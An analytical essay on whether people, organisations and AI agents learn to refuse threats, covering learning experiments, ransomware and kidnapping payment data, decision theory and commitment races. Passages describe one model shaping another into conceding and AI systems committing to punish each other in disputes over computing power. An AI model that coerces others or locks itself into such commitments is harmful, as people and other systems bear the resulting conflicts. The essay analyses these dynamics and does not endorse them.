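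Chicken is closer to the threat game. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other swerves, but disastrous if both do it. When two naive learners played, one always ended up swerving, but which one varied between runs. When the shaper played a learner, the shaper began going straight early in training, and the learner always ended up swerving. Swerving was the learner's best reply to a shaper that went straight, just as conceding is the best reply to a threat that is certain to be carried out.

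Shaping does not always harm the learner. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier of two choices, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner averaged 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which could not bargain in words, so their scores are weak evidence of how easily someone could exploit a current system. They also retrained the learner on its games with the shaper. A model that is not trained on such games would not be open to the same influence, though the experiment by Weis and colleagues suggests that a model might be shaped just by adapting within a conversation.

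### What a target needs to learn

A longer memory makes a target harder to train. Suppose the owner meets a new diner each time, with e = 0.1 and r = 0, so refusing is the better policy. If she still moves her estimate 30 per cent of the way towards each new result, a single executed threat makes her concede permanently. About 65 per cent of such owners would stop refusing within ten threats, and nearly all would eventually.

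If an owner instead gives equal weight to every past refusal, one bad result among many no longer changes her mind. Even so, about 44 per cent of these owners would eventually stop refusing, mostly because a diner carried out one of the first four threats. Once they concede, they get no more evidence about refusing, so they don't correct the mistake.

Shared records largely solve this problem. If 100 owners each refuse one threat and pool the results, refusing has less than a one in a thousand chance of looking worse than conceding. A diner who wants to train one of them also has much less influence, because a single bad review raises the pooled estimate by only 0.1. The record can omit concessions, which targets like to hide. But threateners have good reason to publicise the threats they carry out, so owners who rely on news reports may overestimate e.

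Records also make owners harder to coerce only to the extent that the facts favor resisting. If e is 0.3 and r is 0, every owner will learn from an accurate record to concede.

Memory can also help a player to recognise an extortioner. Knight and colleagues developed a test that uses past moves to estimate how likely a player is to cooperate after each possible outcome of a round, then measures how close these probabilities are to those of an extortion strategy. The test needs a lot of data because short samples can be misleading. In one 20-round example, an extortioner had a 50% chance of cooperating after rounds in which it alone had cooperated, but it did so only once in five chances. Their tournament matches lasted 2,000 rounds, whereas someone who receives a single ransom demand has no comparable record of past moves.

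Recognising an extortioner is useful mainly if its behaviour can still change. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes unbending strategies, which win a fair split from an extortioner that adjusts its play in response to its own payoff, but only lose points against a fixed program. A target therefore does better if it can tell whether the extortioner is learning, as well as what it is doing now. The extortioner can exploit this by pretending to be unable to change.

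Foresight also has mixed effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cares only about the current round always defects, so nobody can extort it. Against the program described earlier, cooperation is worth trying only if the learner values the next round at more than about 46 per cent of the current one. In the threat game, by contrast, a short-sighted owner concedes, at least when e is above 0.2. If a refusal persuades the diner to stay away, she saves 2 for each later visit he would have made, so she more than recovers the extra 8 if he would have made at least five.

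However, the diner can plan ahead too. Each threat he carries out leaves him 1.5 worse off than staying at home, and one later concession makes up for it. The owner needs four visits without threats to make up for each refusal. If both look equally far ahead, the diner can therefore continue the contest for longer. Foresight protects the owner best when she meets many threateners who will hear of her refusal, because she may then deter all of them by taking a single loss.

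Selection can also act on how agents learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) compares selfish learners, which adopt any small change that raises their own payoff, with fair learners, which mostly adopt changes that narrow the gap between payoffs when it is large and changes that raise the total payoff when it is small. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of simulations, while a selfish learner and a fair learner usually cooperated.

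McAvoy and colleagues found that selection favoured selfish learning when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies, but a fairer rule could replace it when learning rules changed more slowly and agents competed on their long-run results. They also found that selfish learning could not fully explain how people behave when fairness conflicts with earning more.

The fairer rule would partly resist a fixed extortioner, because the gap between the two players' payoffs grows as the learner complies. It would not necessarily resist threats. If a diner is certain to carry out his threat, conceding leaves the owner at −2 and the diner at 1.5, while refusing leaves them at −10 and −1.5. Conceding makes the gap smaller and the total higher, so a learner using this rule would give in.

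## Do people and organisations under real threats learn to refuse?

Ransomware gangs and kidnappers threaten many targets one after another, and several organisations track how often those targets pay. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files. The criminals demand money for the key, and many now also copy the data and threaten to publish it. Victims pay much less often than in 2019, but whether they have become harder to coerce depends on why they pay less often.

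### How many ransomware victims pay

Coveware, a firm that advises ransomware victims and negotiates for them, has one of the longest records of how often victims pay. About 85 per cent paid in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, which cites Coveware. The firm's latest detailed report, Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), gives 28 per cent for early 2024, 36 per cent for the following quarter and a record low of 19 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, fewer than one in four paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), which also cites Coveware.

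Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a steeper fall in the share of victims who pay. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives its rates as 78.9 per cent for 2022, 62.8 per cent for 2024 and 28 per cent for 2025. The last drop seems to overstate the real change, because Coveware's rate was already between 25 and 36 per cent throughout 2024 and fell only a little in 2025. Some of the drop may come from how Chainalysis counts victims.

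Other companies find very different rates. Coalition (2026), a cyber insurer, reports that 86 per cent of businesses refused to pay in 2025. Sophos (2026), a security company, found in a survey that 48 per cent of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to its four-year average of about 50 per cent. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* ("Ransomware: fewer than 10% of victims pay the ransom", 2026) summarises a count of decisions that became public.

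| Who counts | What it sells | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | Advice and backup software | Its own cases, April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Chainalysis | Tracing of payments | Victims in 2025 | 28% |
| Coalition | Insurance | Businesses in its 2025 claims data | 14% |
| Sophos | Security products | Surveyed victims with encrypted data | 48% |
| DCOD | News | Victims whose decision became public, January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |

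Most of the gaps have ordinary explanations. Victims who pay have good reason to keep quiet, so publicly known decisions overstate how often victims refuse. Sophos's figure covers only victims who had lost access to their data, while Coveware also handles cases in which thieves copied data but encrypted nothing. Only 15 per cent of victims in those theft-only cases paid, so a shift from encryption to theft would lower Coveware's overall payment rate even if each kind of victim paid as often as before. Coveware also warns that its cases are not a representative sample.

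Official data can't yet show whether people and organisations learn to refuse. The British government believes many serious cases go unreported, and only about 300 businesses voluntarily reported an attack through its main scheme in the past year.

Attacks have not fallen along with payments. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, in The Record, reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025 and expects the total to approach $900 million as it identifies more. Chainalysis similarly raised its 2024 total from $813 million to $892 million, so gangs' income was roughly flat while the attacks they claimed rose by 50 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year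 earlier, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them. Gangs publish victims' names partly to press them to pay, so a fall in payments may itself increase the number of claimed attacks.

### Why fewer victims pay

In the threat game, a target that concedes is safe. A ransomware victim may pay and suffer the harm anyway. If q is the chance of that, paying loses c + qd on average and refusing loses ed, so once a threat has arrived, paying is better only if

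(e − q)d > c.

Good backups lower d, because a company that can restore its files does not need the key. Coalition gives backups much of the credit, and so does a Coveware specialist interviewed in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). Both have an interest in this explanation, since Coalition insures companies against such losses and Coveware's owner, Veeam, sells backup software. The public cases offer some support. DCOD reports that about 19 per cent of victims paid Akira, a gang that locks machines completely, compared with under 9 per cent for LockBit. But backups do nothing to stop a gang publishing stolen data, so something else must explain why victims of pure data theft are the least likely to pay.

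Loss of trust in the criminals' promises, which raises q, fits those cases better. With c = 2, d = 10 and e = 0.5, paying stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 0.3. A victim of encryption can test a key at once, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. When police broke up LockBit's operation in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid the gang to delete it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the case of Klue, a software company from which a gang stole customer data in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid for the data's deletion, but a second gang had samples of it and threatened the customers again. The specialist in the ASCII.jp interview knew of one victim that had paid eight times.

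Law and insurance have also weakened the case for paying a ransom. According to LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques*, organisations have realised that paying attackers to delete stolen data doesn't free them from their duty to report the breach and does little to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Insurers help their clients recover without paying. North Carolina and Florida have barred their public bodies from paying since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK: Kein Geld mehr für Erpresser*.

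Several of these explanations depend on learning, since a company has to find out that gangs break their promises. Coveware thinks one experience of extortion teaches a large company that it gains little by dealing with the thieves, but that first-time victims are still strongly inclined to pay because they fear the loss. Most companies will face such a demand rarely, if at all, so they depend on what advisers have seen elsewhere. Coveware's cases give them a pooled record of such experience. A similar record would keep restaurant owners from drawing conclusions from one bad review.

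The fall from 85 to 19 per cent happened mostly because companies changed what they did while staying in business. The failure of firms that paid can explain very little of it. The ratio of payers to refusers fell by a factor of about 24 in roughly seven years. For business failures alone to produce that, more than a third of the firms disposed to pay would have had to disappear every year, on top of normal failures, although gangs attack only some of them in any year. Nothing in the reports of Coveware or Coalition suggests bankruptcies on that scale.

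Many people and organisations that refuse probably remain vulnerable to threats. A company that refuses because it has backups, or because it doubts that the gang will keep its word, would still pay a gang that it trusted and that could do it enough harm. Victims in the public cases that DCOD describes also seem to have weighed the price, which gangs can adjust. The median demand that they refused was $700,000, while the median in cases that ended in payment was $250,000.

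### The British plan to ban payments

A legal ban can make organisations refuse even if they haven't learned to. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransoms. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will be included in the National Security Bill. It is not yet law, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* found no timetable or explanation of how the government would enforce it. The BBC reported that the ban would also cover demands over stolen data and that offenders would face fines.

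Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay ransoms. CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* reports that medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid. Those reports would give Britain something close to an official payment rate, which would be more useful than any of the figures in the table.

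The ban is a commitment in the sense used so far, because a hospital manager who wants to pay no longer can. It may change behaviour a lot if British public bodies resemble those in Sophos's international survey, where 72 per cent of state and local government organisations had paid, the highest share of any sector. But one security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that many British public bodies already had policies against paying.

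It is less certain that gangs would leave those bodies alone. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 60 per cent of respondents to the government's consultation expected the ban to deter attacks, but that is only opinion. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that some participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London think tank, doubted it would, arguing that most attackers are opportunists who do not choose Britain in particular. If attackers target any network they can enter, r stays low even if the law firmly forbids payment.

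The participants also pointed out that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. If they now pay about as often and as much as other victims, gangs would keep more than nine-tenths of their income even if every British victim refused. Deterrence is a public good here too, and Britain alone can supply little of it. Even a gang that noticed the ban could switch to British companies it didn't cover.

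### What gangs do when victims refuse

With the game's numbers and e = 0.1, threats stop being profitable once fewer than about 29 per cent of targets concede. Most estimates of the payment rate are now below that, yet attacks continue to rise. One likely reason is that threats have become easier to make. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a Nord Security researcher explains that stealing data takes less work than encrypting it, so one group can hit many victims at once. If t fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the game, threats would remain profitable until fewer than 10 per cent of targets conceded.

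Publishing stolen data also takes a gang very little money or effort, so k is small and e can be high. In 2026 the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused a demand of $12.3 million, and the state government of Berlin refused one of about $2.3 million. In both cases the gang published the data.

Initial ransom demands in Coalition's claims rose by 47 per cent in 2025, but LeMagIT, drawing on several studies, reports that the median demand fell. Both could be right if gangs have split into two kinds. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes some gangs that attack many medium-sized companies with lower demands, and others that spend more on breaking into large ones. Akira takes the first approach, and its victims pay more often than average.

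Gangs that pursue the second approach look for targets with a larger d. In the second quarter of 2026 a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential files from prominent law firms, which then paid large sums to keep them private. The average payment in Coveware's data rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million, although the median halved to $150,000 and the share of victims that paid fell to a record low. Counting the victims that paid nothing, gangs took more than twice as much per case as in the previous quarter. In the third quarter the average fell to just over $1 million and the median rose to $400,000, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the long-run trend.

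Gangs have also responded to refusal by finding new ways to get into companies' systems. SecurityBrief UK reports that they bribe employees of well-defended companies, and in 2025 one gang offered a BBC employee a share of the ransom in return for access. After the South African company MIP Holdings paid a gang to delete its data, the gang began demanding money from MIP's clients.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

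Kidnapping for ransom is much older than ransomware, and a few governments have refused to pay for decades. The American policy dates from 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon told a reporter that the government would not give in to blackmail. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that the kidnappers heard the news on the radio and, hours later, murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer became general policy. Britain has a similar policy, while several continental European governments are known to pay.

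Supporters of a no-concessions policy accept that refusing may harm the present captive but expect it to prevent later kidnappings. Three studies bear on this. Two reach opposite conclusions about deterrence: Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, and New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from an American think tank. The third is a review by a researcher who had also worked on many kidnapping cases, Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*

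| Study | Data | Method | Finding on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Terrorist kidnappings, 1978–2013, in three groups of countries that concede more or less often | Statistical model in which the rate of kidnapping can jump at unknown dates | Kidnappers' successes led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26–57% more over the whole period |
| New America | 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001 | Comparison by nationality | No clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took |
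| Jenkins | RAND case studies from the 1970s and later research | Review of cases and studies | Early cases showed little correlation between policy and further kidnappings |

Part of the conflict between the first two studies disappears because they address different questions. Brandt and his co-authors examine whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers get what they want, while New America examines whether kidnappers avoid citizens of countries that refuse. Both findings can be true if kidnappers cannot tell, or don't care, which country their victims come from. Each ransom then makes kidnapping in general more attractive, and citizens of countries that refuse share the danger with everyone else.

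Both methods have weaknesses. A state's collapse could bring more successful kidnappings and more kidnappings afterwards, without one causing the other. The model allows for sudden changes in the rate, but may not remove every common cause. New America's comparison uses raw totals: 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British hostages. The United States has roughly five times the population of any of the other three countries, so kidnappers took fewer Americans per inhabitant. But they took about as many Britons as French people, despite Britain's refusal to pay. A fair test would account for how many citizens of each country lived or travelled where kidnappers operate.

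Todd Sandler, who co-wrote the 2016 study, accepts that refusing to pay does not protect Americans completely. In the University of Texas at Dallas's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), he says Americans are the most frequent victims whatever their government does, but he expects that paying would make things worse.

The evidence on what happens to captives is clearer. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, compared with 33 per cent of British and 25 per cent of American hostages. New America attributes this difference partly to America's prominence as an enemy and partly to the refusal to make concessions.

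Of 100 captives whose governments pay, about 19 would not be freed. If paying raises kidnappings by 64 to 87 per cent, a government that refused would face 53 to 61 kidnappings instead of 100. At the American rate, 40 to 46 of those captives would not be freed, more than twice as many as if the government paid. To break even at these rates, refusing would have to prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because the estimate by Brandt and his colleagues is about successful negotiations and not a change of national policy.

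This leaves out the harm that ransom money does later. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a New York Times investigation that put al-Qaeda's income from kidnapping at $125 million at least. Ransoms mattered less to the Islamic State, which got at most about 4 per cent of its income from them in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*.

### Why kidnappers may not recognise a refuser

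A no-concessions policy deters kidnappers only if they know whom it covers before they act. Gunmen who stop a car may see that the passengers are foreign without knowing which country they come from. By the time they read the passports, they already hold the captives and have little reason to let them go. New America finds that kidnappings follow instability in countries such as Iraq and Yemen more than the targeting of particular nationalities, which suggests that r is low.

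A hostage's nationality also doesn't determine who will pay. The American policy binds the government, but Jenkins notes that it was never meant to stop families and employers from negotiating. Kidnappers may therefore expect money from an American's relatives even if they fully believe the official policy. Insurance can make relatives better able to pay. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill. In that model, a family should insure only partially if being insured makes kidnapping more likely.

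Governments have also made their refusals hard to believe. Most European governments deny paying ransoms, although some of them do pay. In the 1980s, the United States violated its own policy by secretly selling arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. Jenkins's early research found that when rescuers freed hostages by force, terrorists elsewhere thought the rescue was a cover story for a ransom payment.

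Some kidnappers know the policy and aren't deterred, because they want publicity or a killing they can film. In the game, such a kidnapper gains from carrying out the threat, so k is negative. With k = −1, a kidnapper who threatens a known refuser and kills the captive ends up 0.5 better off than if he had made no threat, even without a ransom, so a reputation for refusing can't deter him. Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and destroying their groups reduces kidnapping most. But Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, perhaps because many belonged to religious extremist groups.

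Selection has had almost no effect on governments' ransom policies, since no state disappears because it pays a ransom. Governments change these policies by political decision, sometimes only in part. The United States paid the Barbary pirates of North Africa around 1800 but refuses to pay terrorists today. France decided in 2010 to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 deaths of French hostages in New America's database came after the failed raid that marked the change. France never stopped paying altogether, and in 2014 it paid the Islamic State for hostages.

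## Would a rational agent refuse threats, and does competition favour such agents?

The planned British ban on ransom payments would take the choice away from managers who would otherwise pay. Some decision theorists believe that a fully rational agent would not need such a ban, because it would refuse threats whenever a policy of refusing served it better than giving in. If they are right, and competition favours rational agents, competition might produce agents that refuse threats.

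### Three theories and one blackmail letter

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories of rational choice, partly through a story about blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts people's behaviour perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay. The target learns by letter that the program is running.

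Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. The target cannot now change the fact that the program is running. She would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to hear about herself. Once she has read the letter, the news that she will refuse would mean that she is about to lose $1,000,000, so she pays too.

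Under functional decision theory, one of a family often called logical decision theories, an agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure that others can also work out. Both her act and the blackmailer's prediction depend on that procedure. If it leads her to pay, the blackmailer has foreseen this and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer would have foreseen that and never started the program. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter, and a blackmailer who knows this does not threaten her.

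Real blackmailers make mistakes. Suppose that this one wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average, while an agent that pays always gets the letter and loses $1,000, so the functional agent still refuses. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

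This is the condition e(1 − r)d < c again, with e = 1 and 1 − r equal to the blackmailer's error rate. Functional decision theory therefore sometimes recommends conceding. If diners always carried out their threats when refused, a restaurant owner who followed the theory and acted alone would hand over the meal unless more than 80 per cent of diners recognised refusers and did not threaten them.

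Evidential agents are also open to a trick that involves no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if it is false and she will respond by paying him $1,000, or if it is true and she will not pay. His letter explains all this. If she is an evidential agent, she pays because paying would be evidence that the house is sound, even though it has no effect on the termites. She has termites as often as anyone else, and loses $1,000 whenever the rumour is false. Causal and functional agents would not pay.

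Yudkowsky and Soares believe that their theory does best in all "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma, but they have no formal test of fairness. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Journal of Philosophy, 2020), but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that academic decision theorists do not take it very seriously.

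### Someone who is already facing a threat

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the 2017 paper for a journal, rejects the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a man who has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not perfect. The victim is certain that he will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks that he should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom receive such demands, but this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

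Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. The two sides also disagree about fewer cases than his example may suggest. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million by mistake. If the blackmailer made that mistake with one refuser in a thousand, the functional agent would pay too.

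One defence of refusing, which a commenter passed on from another forum, is that the victim cannot be sure he is real. A predictor has to imagine how the victim would respond, and if the imagined victim refuses, the real one never receives the threat. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better, because the answer depends on how one measures success. Once a threat has arrived, a causal agent does much better by paying than a functional agent does by refusing. Over a lifetime, a functional agent may do better because it receives fewer threats, and Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average than selfish causal ones. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its choices turn out across many decision problems, however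 those problems arose.

Replicator dynamics compare average payoffs over all encounters, including those in which nobody made a threat, whereas Schwarz prefers a different test. If r is high enough, competition could therefore favour refusers even if Schwarz is right that refusing is irrational.

Selection can also favour a choice that is bad for the agent by its own standards. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist, so the theory advises him to have them. Schwarz counts this against the theory because someone who followed causal decision theory would have a happier life, though he would leave no descendants.

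To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent cares about. Such an agent would refuse to give in to threats if it had enough pride, like the restaurant owner who hates being bullied, and people who know this would have no reason to threaten it.

This table compares the material losses of four kinds of owner for each threatener they meet. It assumes that e = 1, that diners recognise every kind of refuser equally well, and that the last two kinds of owner know r.

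| Owner | Average loss if r = 0.9 | Average loss if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, cares only about money | 2 | 2 |
| Causal, too proud ever to concede | 1 | 5 |
| Causal, binds herself in advance to refuse if that is the better policy | 1 | 2 |
| Functional | 1 | 2 |

When few diners can tell which owners refuse threats, an owner who follows functional decision theory gives in, so she does better than the proud owner, who still refuses. But she does no better than an owner who follows causal decision theory and has the foresight to commit herself in advance.

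### Does competition reward the theory?

That tie is central to DiGiovanni's case against a selection pressure towards functional decision theory and similar theories. He has some sympathy with their advice, but treats whether agents that follow it gain more resources as a separate question. Before any threat arrives, causal agents can already see the advantage of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that causal and evidential agents would pay for a chance to commit to refusing their blackmailer.

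Causal agents can also make commitments that depend on what the other side does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent normally defects. But it could submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and each agent chose its program only for its effect on a rival that can read it.

DiGiovanni also thinks that everyday situations seldom distinguish between the theories. Suppose a job candidate's confident manner impresses an interviewer. Some theorists think the interviewer is responding to a prediction of how boldly the candidate will act. DiGiovanni gives a simpler explanation, which is that the candidate's earlier decision to be bold made her manner confident, and her manner impressed the interviewer. Similarly, an owner who decides in the morning to refuse threats may look so determined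 that a diner never threatens her.

Functional agents might still have an advantage as a group. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all ten follow causal decision theory and know this about each other, normally none of them votes. Ten functional agents all vote, because each sees that the others are reasoning in the same way.

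Functional restaurant owners could use the same reasoning to stop threats. Suppose e = 1, r = 0, and 60 of 100 owners are functional and know it. They would all refuse and the threats would stop, but the 40 causal owners would benefit equally because deterrence is a public good here. If only 40 owners were functional, their refusals would not stop the threats, so they would concede like everyone else. In both cases, functional owners end up no richer than their neighbours, so selection does not make them more common.

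Some training methods may even work against functional behaviour. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn by estimating the value of each action. Under certain assumptions, these programs can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, under which an agent that expects to follow the policy sees no better action. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. The programs can settle only on taking both boxes, as causal agents do, even though an accurate predictor will then have left the closed box empty.

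A learner of this kind would probably concede in the threat game. If e = 1, it loses 2 whenever it concedes to a threat and 10 whenever it refuses one. This comparison leaves out threats that were never made because it refuses, so it learns to concede even if r = 0.9. A developer who trained several versions and kept the one with the best total score would keep a refuser, because the total includes encounters in which nobody made a threat.

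### Has an agent that commits become a different agent?

Commenters on DiGiovanni's essay objected that a causal agent that commits in this way has in effect been replaced. The commenter interstice suggested that if causal agents have to bind themselves to act like functional ones, that is a selection pressure towards functional theories. Chris Leong argued that if causal agents often turn themselves into functional agents, causal decision theory is losing the competition.

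DiGiovanni answers that the commitment covers much less than the theory, because it applies only where other agents can observe it and respond. It gives the agent no reason to behave like a functional agent elsewhere. He compares such an agent to a consequentialist, who believes that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Someone who follows strict rules because doing so has good results is still a consequentialist.

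The two sides tested this on a hypothetical bet. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid. A causal agent who hears of the bet beforehand commits to paying, since this gains her $4,950 on average. But according to DiGiovanni, an agent who first hears of the bet after losing the toss just loses $100 if she pays, and competition would select against her.

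DiGiovanni's conclusion holds only if the predictor could not have known her disposition. If the predictor had read it before the toss, agents disposed to pay would gain $4,950 on average, whether or not they ever had a chance to commit, and selection would favour them. This fits DiGiovanni's own view that competition rewards dispositions that lead observers to treat an agent better. So whether functional agents have an advantage depends largely on how often others can read dispositions that the agents had no chance to commit to.

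Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, doubted that there would be a causal agent to replace. An AI system may follow no clear decision theory until it adopts one, and the first one it adopts might already resemble functional decision theory.

DiGiovanni's argument does little to weaken the claim that competition favours refusing threats, since a causal agent that has bound itself to refuse deters a blackmailer as well as a functional agent does. It does more to weaken the premise that agents will also refuse new kinds of threat. A functional agent would apply the same reasoning to a threat that nobody had foreseen, but a causal agent is bound only by the commitments it has thought to make. It could make a very broad commitment, as interstice suggested, but if competition rewards only the commitments that others observe, it gives agents little reason to make any others.

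### When both sides commit

A threatener can commit too. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Such agents tend to give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating. When two such agents meet, each therefore gains by committing first. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

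The order in which the agents learn about each other matters more than clock time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has lost the race. Kokotajlo worries that this will push agents to commit before they have thought carefully, and that two of them may make incompatible commitments.

This can happen even if both sides only want to protect themselves. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One measures demands against the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

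Suppose systems A and B have to divide 10 units of computing power, and B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each system 5 units, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, or about 6.7 units to 3.3, because A could have used all 10 and B only 5. If A insists on 6.7 and B on 5, their demands add up to 11.7 units. Each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, so they fight, as their commitments require.

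DiGiovanni argues that a target might fail to avoid this even if it makes a fair demand and refuses anything worse. A sensible opponent would accept the demand if it chose its policy in response to the target's, but it may not choose that way. The target deliberately didn't, because that would have made it exploitable, and the opponent may reason likewise.

Two agents may still make incompatible demands if both are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything. If neither lets the other's demand influence its own, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each has a reason to go straight if it expected, before it learned anything, that the other would probably swerve. This can happen even if they share the same decision theory, because they may model the situation differently or have different evidence about their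 opponents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each, and then lists fallback outcomes that are worse for both but especially for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Two sides with somewhat different ideas of fairness should find an outcome both accept, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand.

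DiGiovanni sees a difficulty in getting both sides to take part in such a procedure. An aggressor may be confident that the other side will back down without it. The procedure lets the other side safely demand more, so such an aggressor does better to stay out. The other side could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. People seldom get into them, but he gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might do so more often. A system could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and some systems may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. People's inability to commit often protects them. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things could have gone badly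 if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

There is no agreed solution to commitment races. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could avoid the problem by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, though he still thought his method might prevent a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

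### Yielding some of the time

A target can refuse some of the time instead of always or never. DiGiovanni describes a common proposal to reject unfair demands with a probability that increases with how unfair they are. Suppose that a responder in the ultimatum game thinks an even split of 10 is fair, and a proposer offers her 4. If she accepts with a probability just below five in six, the proposer gets slightly less on average than the 5 he would get from an even split, and she still gets 4 most of the time.

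This makes honest disagreements less damaging. In the dispute over computing power, B could accept A's demand for 6.7 units with a probability just below 75 per cent. A would then average slightly less than the 5 units B considers fair, and they would fail to agree only about a quarter of the time. This works only if B can still respond to A's demand, which it can't do if both have already bound themselves.

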